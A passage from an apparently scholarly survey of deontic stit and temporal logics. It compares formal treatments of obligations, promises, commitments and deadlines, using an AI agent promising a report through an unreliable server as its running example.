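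For two agents with two choices each and a duty that can be violated, van Berkel and Lyon find only three possible patterns of 0s and 1s. Later duties cannot arise in the first pattern if at least one agent has complied, or in the second if at least one agent has violated its duty. In the third, later duties can arise only if exactly one agent has complied. Van Berkel and Lyon leave open which richer assignment of values would be best, but note that real numbers can always leave room for contrary-to-duty obligations.

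### Ten meanings of "ought implies can"

Van Berkel and Lyon formalize ten readings of "ought implies can". Traditional deontic stit validates all ten, but five of them hold only for a strengthened kind of duty.

| "Ought" implies | If i ought to see to it that φ, then | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | i has no duty to see to ¬φ | plain |
| actual possibility | ◇φ | plain |
| ability | ◇[i]φ | plain |
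| violability | ◇¬φ | deliberative |
| refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]φ | deliberative |
| opportunity | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | deliberative |
| ability and opportunity | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | deliberative |
| control | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | strongly deliberative |
| being normatively possible | O_i ◇φ | plain |
| being normatively able | O_i ◇[i]φ | plain |

The plain operator makes everything settled obligatory. At m1, for example, A "ought to see to it" that it has promised, a duty that nothing could now violate. A *deliberative* duty excludes such cases by adding the condition ◇¬φ, much as the deliberative stit does. The strong version adds ◇[i]¬φ, which requires that the agent itself can ensure the violation. These conditions make violability true by definition, along with half of control, and van Berkel and Lyon acknowledge that one may consider the solution ad hoc.

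The readings differ on the promised report. At m1, A can guarantee a report by time 3 or refrain from guaranteeing one, but it cannot guarantee that there will be no report by then. On the control reading, which van Berkel and Lyon find in the philosopher Michael Stocker, A would therefore have no duty at m1 to deliver by time 3. That seems too strict, since A's inability to guarantee failure wouldn't excuse it from delivering.

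At m2, by contrast, A can guarantee failure by waiting but cannot guarantee success. The report is still possible and not yet settled, so the opportunity reading allows a duty to deliver it, while the ability reading does not. Someone who thinks that A's duty lasts until the deadline might therefore want to require opportunity but not ability. Van Berkel and Lyon's weaker logics permit this by letting a choice cell contain both ideal and non-ideal histories, so one could mark h2 as ideal for A and h3 as not. But then whether A lives up to the ideal depends on the server, and the operator means only "it ought to be the case for A that the report arrives". This is equivalent to "A ought to see to it that the report arrives" in the traditional logic, but not in the weaker ones.

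Anyone who accepts that obligation implies ability must also accept that it implies actual and logical possibility. E. J. Lemmon denied that it implies even logical possibility, because he thought that people can face real moral dilemmas. Traditional deontic stit rules out such dilemmas. If A promises its only free slot to two users, it cannot have a duty to each of them, since no choice would fulfil both.

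### When the agent doesn't know its options apart

Dominance is defined without reference to what the agent knows, and Horty later found three puzzles that arise from this. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes them. In each, someone places a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and hides it. An agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing, but the payment for refraining varies.

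In this case the coin has already landed, unlike in the gambling case. The agent cannot tell whether it is at a moment where the coin is heads up or one where it is tails up. If refraining pays €5, the only optimal choice is to bet on heads at the first moment and on tails at the second. The agent therefore knows that it ought to gamble, although it may end up with nothing.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep this as the *objective* ought and add a *subjective* one. For the subjective ought, they compare two choices at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, matching each choice with its counterpart there. "Bet on heads" pays 10 at one such moment and 0 at the other, "bet on tails" pays the reverse, and "refrain" pays 5 at both. No choice dominates another, so the agent has no subjective duty to gamble.

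| Refraining pays | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | to gamble | no duty to gamble |
| €10 | no duty to refrain | to refrain |
| €0 | to win | no duty to win |

In the last case, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list refraining among the subjectively optimal choices, but it doesn't meet their definition, because a bet on heads pays at least as much as refraining at both moments and more at one. The agent therefore has a subjective duty to bet, but still has no subjective duty to win.

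Suppose that an AI agent A can send the report through either of two servers, one of which has crashed, and cannot tell which. Objectively, A ought to use the working server and so ought to see to it that the report arrives. A's only subjective duty is to try one of the servers. The subjective ought has its own version of "ought implies can": if i subjectively ought to see to φ, then i can *knowingly* see to φ. The objective ought doesn't imply that i can do so knowingly.

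Horty's own solution uses action types, which Horty and Pacuit (2017) added to stit in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*. Betting on heads then counts as the same type of action at both moments. According to Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, Horty's solution gives virtually the same verdicts, but an agent in his models cannot know which action it is performing.

Neither the objective nor the subjective ought uses probabilities. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a third ought that does, which requires whatever is guaranteed by every choice with the highest expected value. In its example, an anaesthetist's patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart wrongly implies an empty stomach. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the stomach is empty and −1 if it is full, because the patient then dies. Withholding it is worth 0. Objectively,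 the anaesthetist ought to withhold it, because the stomach is full. Subjectively, there is no duty either way, because neither choice is better in both cases. But if the anaesthetist gives probability p to an empty stomach, the anaesthetic has expected value p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the belief-based duty is to give it whenever p is above one half. An anaesthetist who does so causes the patient's death, but there is good reason to excuse them because they did their duty given their beliefs.

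An ought based on expected value is more natural for agents that learn from rewards, but it needs more information. To rate waiting at m1, A needs both the probability that the server will be up at m2 and the probability that A will decide to try. Such an ought can also require gambles. If the coin in Horty's original case had a 60 per cent chance of winning, staking the $5 would be worth $6 on average, and the gambler would be obliged to stake it.

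Dominance explains why the ability reading, O_i φ → ◇[i]φ, holds for the objective ought. With finitely many choices, at least one is optimal, because strict dominance has no cycles. If O_i φ is true, that optimal choice guarantees φ, so [i]φ holds on every history in its cell and ◇[i]φ holds at the moment. The same argument works in the neutral logic, with an ideal cell in place of an optimal choice. In both cases the choice that guarantees φ must be available at the moment the duty holds, which is a problem for promises about later acts.

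## How can a promise be written as a formula?

The word "promise" can refer to an act, to its content or to the resulting duty. In the report example, the act is A's promising at m0, written [A]X *promised*, which is true at m0 on h1 to h5. The content is that the report will be in by time 3. Seen from m0, this is XXX *filed*, which is true on h1 and h2 only. The duty is the one A has to its user from then on. It needs a formula that is false at m0 and true at m1 if A has promised, and this is by far the hardest of the three formulas to find.

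The words "I promise" are not a reliable sign of a promise. In *An Update Semantics for Promises and Other Obligation-Creating Speech Acts*, Kurji (2012) describes someone who asks a friend for a huge favour and gets a nod, which seems to be a promise. A mother who "promises" to cut off the family's internet unless her child tidies up is making a threat. A promise is also more than a statement of intention. If I say "I will pick you up at the airport", you may expect me there, but if I promise to, you have a moral claim on me. English uses "promise" both for committing to an action and for vouching for a fact, whereas Dutch uses *beloven* for the first and *verzekeren* for the second.

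Even a plain "I will file it" has some normative effect. Belnap held, as Müller summarizes it, that an assertion about an open future can be assessed at a later moment and that until then its significance lies in its normative consequences. He drew on Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1990 theory of what it is to give one's word to explain those consequences. A promise adds a duty to make the assertion true, whereas a weather program that forecasts rain has to answer for the forecast but has no duty to make it rain.

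### A power to create duties

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory duties are peculiar because people take them on voluntarily and owe them only to the promisee. They also seem to arise just because the promisor wills them. Hume thought this was as mysterious as transubstantiation, and explained promises through a social convention instead. Later philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart, Joseph Raz and David Owens, accept that people have a *normative power*, an ability to change duties and rights by acts intended to change them. Raz justifies this power by its value to the people who have it, since they can use it to cooperate and to shape their own lives.

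Rong and Ding formalize such powers in their discrete-time logic. They start from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished relations such as claim and duty from the powers that alter them. Their formula for agent a's power to bring about φ is ◇[a]Xφ, which means that a has a choice now that guarantees φ at the next moment. Suppose a has received an offer for a phone. By accepting, a can create two duties, which φ describes: a ought to hand over the price, and the other party ought to hand over the phone.

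In the report example, A's power is written ◇[A]X O_A XX *filed*. Suppose filing is the only choice permitted to A at m1. Then O_A XX *filed* is true at m1, because the only permitted cell is {h1} and *filed* is true at time 3 on h1. All the histories in the cell "promise" at m0 go through m1, so [A]X O_A XX *filed* is true at m0 on each of them, and ◇[A]X O_A XX *filed* is therefore true at m0 on all six histories. On h0, A has this power but doesn't use it. At time 1 on h0 it is settled that no report will come, so A has no duty to deliver one.

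Four of Rong and Ding's axioms determine how the duty behaves.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □φ → O_i φ | whatever is settled is trivially obligatory |
| O_i φ → ¬O_i ¬φ | an agent's duties don't conflict |
| O_i φ → O_i [i]φ | a duty is a duty to see to something |
| O_i φ → □O_i φ | present duties are the same on every history through the moment |

The formula for power needs the X because of the last axiom. Without the X, the formula would be ◇[A]O_A φ. But what A ought to do now is already settled and no present choice can change it, so A could give itself a duty only if it already had that duty. Karpov meets the same problem in *What Ought to Be Done for Imperative Logic*, where he treats commands and promises as actions that create obligations. He proves that nobody can see to an obligation in the sense of the deliberative stit, which requires that the result not be settled. He therefore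 uses the achievement stit and evaluates the promise after the event. At m1, A has seen to it that it has a duty, and its choice at m0 is the witness.

Hohfeld insisted that a legal power differs from the physical ability to exercise it, and Rong and Ding concede that ◇ in stit expresses physical possibility. They suggest another formula, □G′([a]φ → Xψ), where G′ means "now and always from now on". It means that whenever a does φ, the legal position ψ follows. If the act is [A]X *promised*, this formula gives the wrong result for the report under the Chellas stit. *Promised* stays true once it is true, so at m1 A again "sees to" its having promised, and the formula would require a fresh duty at m2. With the deliberative stit, the formula correctly counts only the choice at m0.

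Neither formula explains why promising creates a duty. Rong and Ding acknowledge that their models just label some choices as allowed, without explaining why. A follower of Hume and a follower of Raz could both accept ◇[A]X O_A XX *filed* but disagree about what makes it true.

### How waiting cancels the duty

The formula O_A XX *filed* worked at m1 only because filing at once was the sole permitted choice. But A had promised a report by time 3, which allows A to wait. The problem doesn't depend on the deadline, so we can use the simpler formula O_A F *filed*, "A ought to see to it that the report will be in", and assume that each of the six histories continues forever in its last state.

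The axioms also imply the ability principle, O_i φ → ◇[i]φ. If i has no choice that guarantees φ, then ¬[i]φ is settled and so obligatory. This rules out O_i [i]φ, and therefore O_i φ.

At m2, A can try or wait, and neither guarantees a report. O_A F *filed* is therefore false at m2, whichever choices the modeller permits. A had the duty at m1 and lost it by waiting. An agent could thus escape a promise by delaying until it could no longer be sure of keeping it. The modeller can still record that A breached its duty by waiting at m1, but that record is the same on h2, where the user gets the report on time, as on h5, where A never tries.

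The duty vanishes at m2 because the server is unreliable, but it is too strict at m1 because of A's own freedom. Suppose the server is always up, so that h3 and h5 drop out and at m2 trying leads to h2 and waiting to h4. Trying at m2 now guarantees the report, so the duty can hold there. But at m1 the cell "wait" contains both h2 and h4, because A has not yet decided what to do at m2. Waiting at m1 therefore still doesn't guarantee the report, and O_A F *filed* still excludes waiting. An Ockhamist "will" inside the duty doesn't help, because the duty requires a guarantee from the present choice.

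Ordinary promising has a weaker condition on ability, which is that the promisee believes the promisor can deliver. Kurji imagines a homeless man who promises a passer-by a million euros tomorrow in exchange for ten today. Most people would say that he has made no promise, since the passer-by doesn't believe he can pay. If the promisee does believe it but the promisor in fact cannot deliver, there is still a promise, and the promisor breaks it. If the server had been down for good from the start and the user didn't know, A would have broken a promise without ever having had the duty O_A F *filed*.

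### A duty that comes later

For a promise to do something at an unspecified time, Rong and Ding propose F O_a[a]φ instead. The operator F ("will") is outside the obligation, so the formula means that at some time a will have a duty to see to φ. The inner [a] makes no difference, because O_a φ and O_a[a]φ are equivalent in their logic, but the order of F and O matters. O_a Fφ requires a choice now that guarantees φ later, whereas F O_a[a]φ permits a to do nothing until it has the duty.

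The content of the promise must be something that a choice can still affect, such as X *filed*. At every moment of the example, it is settled whether the report is already in, so A "ought to see to it" that the report is in exactly when it is in. F O_A[A] *filed* is therefore equivalent to the prediction F *filed*.

The repair F O_A[A]X *filed* works only if A gets a last chance at which success is certain. A has such a chance at m2 when the server is always up. If A is free to wait at m1 and trying is the only permitted choice at m2, the formula is true at m1 on h2 and h4, and A violates the later duty on h4. With the unreliable server, no choice at m2 guarantees the report, so if A is free to wait at m1, its only duty is the trivial one that arises once the report is filed.

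I doubt that F O_A[A]φ expresses a promise even then. It is a forecast that A will have a duty, and it would be equally true if A had promised nothing but the user's employer were going to order the report tomorrow. It is also false on any history where the duty never arises, so A can avoid the duty if it can steer towards such a history.

Rong and Ding's formula for a loan has a related fault. They use their "until" operator to express that a borrower ought to pay interest until he or she repays the principal, but that operator requires the repayment to happen at some time. The formula is therefore false on a history where the borrower never repays, although the lender would surely say that the duty to pay interest continues.

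### Strategies and living up to a promise

A strategy specifies what an agent will choose at each later moment it might reach. Belnap analysed commitments in terms of strategies, and in a strategic version of stit, an agent can guarantee a result by a series of choices. One could then say that A ought to follow a strategy that guarantees the report. If the server is always up, "wait, then try" is such a strategy, so A may wait at m1.

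With the unreliable server, A can guarantee the report at m1 only by filing at once, and at m2 no strategy guarantees it, so this version of the duty still disappears. Using strategies solves the problem caused by A's own freedom but not the one caused by the server.

Müller (2006), in *A Question of Trust*, holds that commitments differ in how stringent they are, and orders an agent's strategies by stringency. An agent *lives up to* a commitment if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires. Averaging over many commitments gives a measure of how trustworthy the agent is. Müller (2008), in *Living up to one's commitments*, argues that living up to commitments matters more for trust than fulfilling them, and that artificial agents could use a formal model of the relation to cooperate better.

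In the report example, a natural ordering ranks "file at m1" first, then "wait, then try", then "wait, then wait again". If the promise requires at least the middle strategy, A lives up to it on both h2 and h3, though the report arrives only on h2. A user deciding whether to rely on A again has good reason to treat the two alike. A also still has something to do at m2, namely try. But a user who was promised a report and finds on h3 that there isn't one still has a complaint, even though A lived up to its commitment. A strategy is also hard to check in practice, because it covers many histories and a log records only one. For example, a log of h1 doesn't show what A would have done at m2.

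### Marking the broken promise

A different approach is to define a commitment by what counts as breaking it. Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, adds an atomic statement v_i,j for each pair of agents, meaning that i does not fulfil its commitments to j. The idea goes back to Alan Ross Anderson, who reduced "ought" to "necessarily, otherwise there is a violation". Write F′ for "now or later". Agent i is committed to agent j to ensure φ when

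C_i:j φ = □(¬F′[i]φ → G′v_i,j) ∧ ¬[i]φ.

The first half means that on every history where i never sees to φ, i is in violation towards j from now on. The second half means that i is not already seeing to φ, since doing so would discharge the commitment. In Lorini's example, a programme committee member agrees to review papers for a conference chair, and is in violation towards the chair on every history where the reviews never get done.

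Let U be A's user. At m1, v_A,U is true on h3, h4 and h5 because the report never arrives on those histories. On h1 and h2 it can be false, because [A] *filed* becomes true once the report is in. C_A:U *filed* is therefore true at m1, and A may still wait. The formula is also true at m2, where the same histories satisfy the same conditions, so A is still committed although it can no longer guarantee success. At m0 the formula is false, because on h0 A does not file the report but wrongs nobody. The power to promise is ◇[A]X C_A:U *filed*, which is true at m0.

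| Formula | Server may be down at m2 | Server always up |
|---|---|---|
| O_A F *filed* | A may not wait at m1; no duty at m2 | A may not wait at m1; duty possible at m2 |
| F O_A[A]X *filed*, with waiting permitted at m1 | no such duty at m2 | duty at m2 |
| A ought to follow a strategy that guarantees filing | A may not wait at m1; no duty at m2 | A may wait at m1; duty at m2 |
| C_A:U *filed* | A may wait at m1; duty at m2 | A may wait at m1; duty at m2 |

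Lorini's operator gives the intuitive result on h2 partly because it uses the Chellas stit. At time 3 on h2 it is settled that the report is in, so every agent, including A, "sees to it". A stricter stit would count A as breaking its promise on h2, because none of A's choices guaranteed the report. However, the Chellas stit also discharges A if the user gives up and files the report herself. That suits a promise that the rent will be paid, which someone else can fulfil, but not a promise to give a speech, which the promiser must fulfil personally.

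A monitor also could not determine the marker's value just by observing the system, because at m1 the marker is true on h3 and false on h2, and these histories have the same past. The marker becomes settled only when no history with a report remains. In a larger tree where A could still file at time 4, it would not be settled at time 3, because the commitment has no deadline.

A worse problem is that v_A,U covers everything A owes to U. At time 3 on h3, it is settled that A will be in violation forever. The first half of the definition is then true whatever φ is, so by the definition A is now committed to U to do anything it isn't already doing, even something impossible. Giving each promise its own marker would prevent this but would require more atoms.

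The formula C_i:j(φ ∧ ψ) → (C_i:j φ ∧ C_i:j ψ), which Lorini gives as a theorem, is not valid as stated. Suppose A is committed to providing a report together with a summary, and has so far provided only the report. A is still committed to the pair, but by definition it has no commitment to the report, because it is already seeing to that part. The principle needs the extra condition that i is seeing to neither part yet.

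### Debtor, creditor and condition

Munindar Singh, who introduced commitments between agents into the study of multiagent systems in 1991, writes a commitment as C(r, u) in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*. The formula means that a debtor is committed to a creditor that if r holds, u will. In a *practical* commitment, the debtor commits to bringing u about. In a *dialectical* commitment, the debtor commits to the position that u is the case, perhaps only for the sake of argument. A stock quote can be either, since it may state the price or offer to sell at that price. An agent's "I will file it" is similarly ambiguous between a forecast and a promise.

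Most promises in trade have conditions, and Singh takes conditional commitments as basic. An unconditional one has a condition that is always true. Several postulates then describe how commitments work:

- *Discharge*: when u holds, C(r, u) is no longer active.
- *Partial detachment*: if C(r ∧ s, u) and r holds, then C(s, u). A pharmacy has committed to deliver medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to deliver if the customer pays.
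- *Weakening*: if C(r, u ∧ v) and u doesn't yet hold, then C(r, u). The proviso is needed because discharge removes any commitment to what already holds.

Some earlier systems also deleted a commitment as soon as its condition was met. Singh rejects this because the condition of an unconditional commitment is always met, so under that rule no unconditional commitment could exist.

If a merchant's offer means only C(*pay*, *deliver*), a merchant who sends the goods with the offer hasn't made an offer, because delivery has already discharged the commitment. Singh suggests defining the offer as *deliver* ∨ C(*pay*, *deliver*), which is also true in that case.

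Conjunction is a problem for practical commitments, as it is for Lorini's. Someone may promise to lend a friend a car and also promise to lend the friend a motorbike, without promising to lend both at once. Singh's postulate that C(r, u) and C(r, v) yield C(r, u ∧ v) therefore holds for practical commitments only if a constraint is added to the models.

In Singh's semantics, the model specifies at each moment what each debtor is committed to bring about for each creditor. The debtor need not be able to do it, so A's commitment can still hold at m2. The language can express A's commitment to the user, but it has no operator for choice, so it cannot express that A freely took on the commitment at m0 or that A could have guaranteed the report at m1. Lorini's language can express all three, though it has no built-in place for a condition.

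### Duties owed to someone

Singh's and Lorini's formulas both include the promisee, while O_A φ includes only the agent who has the duty. Owens considers the promisee central to promising. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the authority to require you to drive me, and people often want such authority for its own sake. The undirected O_A φ fits better with the view that a broken promise damages a convention. Kurji reports T. M. Scanlon's objection that everyone who takes part in the convention would then have the same complaint as the promisee.

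Suppose A has promised the same report to two users, U and W, and U then tells A not to file it on U's account. According to Kurji, a promisee can cancel the promisor's obligation at any time before performance. A should now owe the report only to W, but O_A F *filed* is true both before and after the cancellation, so it can't express the change because it doesn't specify the promisee.

Karpov indexes each obligation to the person it is owed to. His first formula for a promise means that A has seen to it that, towards U, A ought to see to φ. He then argues that a promise to someone else is always a promise to oneself as well, and nests the two obligations: towards U, it is obligatory that, towards A, A ought to see to φ. In his semantics, the inner obligation is settled at each moment, meaning that it holds on all histories through that moment or on none, so the outer obligation to U has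 no effect. Joining the two obligations with "and" would preserve the obligation to U.

Rong and Ding considered an operator with a second index for the person who is wronged if the duty goes unmet, and agree that it would be more faithful to Hohfeld. They left it out because adding the index is technically trivial without rules for combining an agent's duties to different people into what it ought to do all things considered. The rules are needed when A promises its only free slot to both U and W. O_A can't hold for both promises, but Lorini's commitments can. v_A,W is true on the histories where U gets the slot, v_A,U is true on those where W gets it, and both are true on those where neither does. That seems to describe A's position fairly, since A must wrong someone, but it doesn't determine which user A ought to disappoint.

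## How can a duty with a deadline be stated so that it can be broken?

Lorini's commitment still binds A at m2, but it has no deadline, so in a larger tree A could keep postponing the report without the violation ever becoming settled. Broersen says in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (2006) that every duty to achieve something has this fault if it has no deadline. A smoker who ought to stop some day, O F *stops smoking*, can say at any moment that he will stop later. Most deontic logicians think that a duty nobody can violate is not a duty. Broersen therefore holds that an *achievement obligation*, a duty to bring something about once, needs a condition at which not having done so counts as a violation.

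Some duties seem breakable even without a deadline. A borrower who ought to return a library book some day violates that duty at once by burning the book. Broersen accepts the example but thinks it shows little. A smoker who ought to stop some day cannot destroy the possibility of stopping, so at least some duties need a deadline before they can be violated. It would also be odd if a duty to return a book required only that the borrower not destroy it. One could add a duty to keep the return possible, which the borrower violates by burning the book, but someone who leaves the book on a shelf for forty years complies with that duty too.

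For a fixed date, Rong and Ding suggest repeating the operator X, which gives O_A XX *filed*. That duty forbade A to wait at m1 and lapsed at m2 if A waited anyway. A usable deadline duty must not require A's present choice to guarantee the report.

### A marker at the deadline

*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer, 2004) defines a duty with a deadline by what must hold if the agent fails. It builds on *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1997), which describes an intelligent agent's agenda as a set of duties with time limits.

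Let ρ be the required result, δ the deadline condition and V a marker meaning "there is a violation". O(ρ ≤ δ) is true at a moment m if the following holds on every history through m: wherever δ arrives and ρ has not occurred at any moment from m up to and including that one, V is true. In the notation of CTL, this is

¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬V)),

where U means "until". No path leads to a moment with δ but without V unless ρ occurs on the way.

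In the report example, let *time3* be true only at time 3. At m1, O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) does not require the marker on h1 or h2, where the report is filed by time 3. The report is not filed by then on h3, h4 or h5, so all three must have the marker at time 3. If they do, the duty holds at m1 and also at m2, where A can no longer guarantee the report. A does not violate the duty by waiting at m1. The formula is false at m0 because h0 reaches time 3 with neither a report nor a marker. A's power to promise is therefore ◇[A]X O(*filed* ≤ *time3*).

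Here the marker depends only on the moment, whereas in Lorini's logic it could differ between two histories through the same moment. A monitor therefore needs only a clock and a record of whether the report has arrived. The marker also appears on h3, where A tried but the server was down; whether A is to blame is a separate question.

The formula is informative only until the deadline. At time 4, *time3* will never be true again, so O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) holds trivially on every history, including h0, where A promised nothing. For the same reason O(ρ ≤ ⊥), a duty whose deadline never comes, is always true. (⊥ is a statement that is always false, and ⊤ one that is always true.)

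### Checking the listed properties

The 2004 paper lists principles that its operator obeys and principles that it avoids. Three entries in the list do not match the definition.

| Principle | 2004 paper | By the definition |
|---|---|---|
| O(ρ ∧ χ ≤ δ) → O(ρ ≤ δ) | valid | valid |
| O(ρ ≤ δ) → O(ρ ≤ δ ∧ γ) | valid | valid |
| Agglomeration in ρ: O(ρ ≤ δ) ∧ O(χ ≤ δ) → O(ρ ∧ χ ≤ δ) | not valid | not valid |
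| Weak agglomeration in δ: O(ρ ≤ δ) ∧ O(ρ ≤ γ) → O(ρ ≤ δ ∧ γ) | not valid | valid |
| Transitivity: O(ρ ≤ δ) ∧ O(δ ≤ γ) → O(ρ ≤ γ) | valid | not valid |
| ¬O(⊥ ≤ ⊤) | valid | not valid |

*Agglomeration in ρ* fails. Suppose an assistant ought to be on the phone to one client by noon and on the phone to another by noon. It calls one at ten and the other at eleven, and no marker appears. Both duties hold, but there is no duty to be on the phone to both at once by noon, because the assistant never was.

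*Weak agglomeration in δ* follows directly. At any moment when δ and γ both hold and ρ has not occurred, O(ρ ≤ δ) alone requires the marker. The principle would also be valid with "δ or γ" as the combined deadline, because one of the two duties would then require the marker.

*Transitivity* fails when δ comes first with a violation and γ comes later without one. Suppose A ought to check some figures before sending them, and ought to send them before a meeting. On the only history, A sends them unchecked at time 1, where the violation marker holds, and the meeting starts at time 2, where it doesn't. The duty to check before sending holds, because the marker holds when A sends them. The duty to send before the meeting holds, because A sends them before it starts. But the meeting starts with the figures unchecked and no marker, so O(*check* ≤ *meeting*) is false.

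*O(⊥ ≤ ⊤)* is a duty to do the impossible by now. Since ⊤ holds at every moment and ⊥ at none, the formula requires the marker V to hold at every moment from now on. A model where V is true everywhere is strange, but it meets this requirement, so the definition doesn't exclude such a duty.

Making markers permanent would restore transitivity, because in the example the marker from time 1 would still hold at the meeting. But after a single violation, V would be true forever, and so would every formula O(ρ ≤ δ), including O(⊥ ≤ ⊤). Lorini's shared marker had much the same problem.

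In 2006, Broersen lists neither transitivity nor ¬O(⊥ ≤ ⊤) as valid, although the definition had changed by then. In the later version, only the first occurrence of δ counts, and weak agglomeration does fail. For example, if δ first occurs at time 1 with a penalty, γ at time 2 with a penalty, and both together at time 3 without one, the two separate duties hold but the combined duty does not.

### When success implies a duty

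The 2004 paper acknowledges an odd consequence of its definition. If ρ is certain to occur before δ, then no history reaches δ without ρ, and O(ρ ≤ δ) is true whatever the markers are. For example, if the server is certain to run its nightly backup by time 3, there is a duty to run it by time 3, even if nobody asked for a backup. The paper attributes the problem to defining a duty only by the conditions for violating it, and proposes adding conditions for success.

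*Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, gives a definition of this kind and also attaches the duty to an agent. Agent a ought to achieve ρ by δ if, on every history, δ arrives at some later moment and a is not in violation before then. If a sees to ρ in time, a must also never be in violation afterwards, and if a does not, a must be in violation from the deadline onwards. Under this definition, a violation marker on h1, where A files at once, is inconsistent with the duty.

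This removes only some of the oddity. An agent that is certain to see to ρ in time, and never violates anything, still satisfies the definition, so it has a duty to do what it was going to do anyway.

The requirement that a itself see to ρ covers cases where, for example, a co-author gets tired of waiting and writes the introduction that someone else had agreed to write. The introduction exists, but the person who owed it hasn't fulfilled the duty. The requirement is harsh for the report, because if seeing to ρ requires a guarantee, the marker must appear even on h2, where the user has the report on time.

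The definition also fails for recurring duties such as rent. Under it, a tenant who pays January's rent on time can never be in violation afterwards, even by failing to pay February's. Dignum and colleagues consider giving every obligation its own marker, but unrelated markers would hide real conflicts. For example, someone may have a duty to pay a conference fee and then, after a budget cut, be forbidden to pay for any conference. These norms conflict, but a logic with unconnected markers cannot derive the conflict.

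*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) replaces the marker with an operator that specifies which agent violated which norm, by doing or omitting what, and when. A violation stays on the record permanently, but its time stamp distinguishes it from later ones, so the record can show that a tenant missed the rent in March and again in May. The record can also include whether the agent has repaired a violation or been punished for it, and violating one norm can trigger another, such as a fine for litter that nobody picks up. The definition still doesn't allow two deadlines under one norm at the same time, so a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until May's is paid or overdue.

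### Strategies and penalties

In the 2006 paper, Broersen moves deadline duties from CTL to *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which can express that a group of agents has a strategy to ensure something whatever the others do. The formula O_A(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) expresses group A's duty to achieve ρ by the deadline δ, and also specifies the penalty ξ. It is true unless A has a strategy that guarantees reaching δ for the first time without having achieved ρ and without incurring the penalty at that point.

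From m1, A has three strategies:

| Strategy | Possible histories | Is failure certain? |
|---|---|---|
| file | h1 | no |
| wait, then try | h2, h3 | no |
| wait, then wait again | h4, h5 | yes |

A can be sure of failing only by waiting twice, so the duty doesn't require a penalty on h3. A can therefore have a duty to deliver by time 3 without being penalized for a server failure, which the 2004 definition did not permit. But the strategic definition is too lenient on the last row. A penalty on h5 alone makes the duty true, because waiting twice could then lead to a penalty. A could ignore its promise while the server was up and suffer no penalty on h4, and the formula for the duty would still be true.

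Because the formula includes the penalty ξ, we can vary it. If ξ is ⊥, the penalty can never occur, so A has no strategy that is certain to miss the deadline, and the norm becomes a constraint on what A can do. If ξ is ⊤, the penalty applies whether or not A meets the deadline, so the duty is empty. An agent with several duties can also compare their penalties.

Broersen treats a duty to do something before δ as a deadline obligation only if the agent cannot prevent δ from arriving. Dutch traffic rules, for example, require drivers to indicate before they turn off, but a driver can comply by never turning off. Broersen calls this kind of duty a *temporal order obligation*. Adding the formula D(δ, n) sets a deadline exactly n steps away, because it requires δ to be true after n steps on every path and at no other time. At m1, for example, D(*time3*, 2) is true.

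If A cannot make sure that δ ever arrives, the definition absurdly implies that A ought to do everything before δ, because A has no strategy that is certain to reach δ without a penalty. Broersen's *deliberate* version removes this consequence by requiring that A have a strategy that is certain to violate the duty. It also deals with the success oddity properly. At time 2 on h1 the report is in, so A can no longer fail to deliver it and has no deliberate duty to deliver it.

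Another variant builds in "ought implies can" by requiring that the agent have a strategy that is certain to achieve ρ while δ is still false. With the unreliable server, this removes the duty at m2, as the ability principle did for O_A. The condition is also slightly stricter than the duty, which allows delivery at the deadline. Even if the server is always up, trying at m2 delivers the report at time 3, exactly at the deadline, so the condition is not met.

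A *maintenance obligation* is a duty to keep something true until a relief condition occurs. Broersen reduces it to an achievement obligation by exchanging the roles of the conditions. The duty to maintain φ until ψ becomes O_A(ψ ≤ ¬φ : ξ), which means ψ must occur no later than the first failure of φ. If A has to keep a connection open until the report is filed, the report must be filed by the time the connection closes. If the connection closes before the report is filed, the penalty applies at that moment.

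Broersen applies these operators to a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to help his neighbours. If he helps, he ought to tell them first that he is coming. If he doesn't help, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't help. In Broersen's version, the man has a duty to help before it is too late, with penalty ξ, and a duty to tell before helping, with penalty ζ. Broersen derives from these a duty to tell before it is too late, with penalty ξ ∨ ζ. But because the man won't help, he also has a duty to keep quiet until then, with a separate penalty for telling. He will suffer ξ whether or not he tells, but he can avoid the penalty for telling by keeping quiet.

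Broersen uses transitivity to derive the duty to tell, and the paper states transitivity as a theorem for deliberate duties. An extended version of the earlier counterexample refutes this theorem. Suppose the man has only two courses of action. He can help without telling and suffer ζ when he helps, or he can stay at home and suffer ξ when it becomes too late. Both duties then hold, and he can violate each of them. But if he helps without telling, he suffers no penalty when it becomes too late, so there is no duty to tell by then. The solution to Chisholm's puzzle still works, because the premise that the man doesn't help rules out helping without telling. The penalty ξ is then unavoidable when it becomes too late, and the duty to tell holds without transitivity.

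### What happens after the deadline

A missed deadline doesn't always end a duty. Whether A should still file at time 4 depends on why the user wanted the report. The report may be useless after a meeting at time 3, or the user may need it for the archive even if it's late. The formula O(*filed* ≤ *time3*) is the same in both cases, so it doesn't specify whether A must still file after the deadline.

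*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies deadlines by the kind of norm they limit, whether the duty continues after the deadline, and whether there is a sanction.

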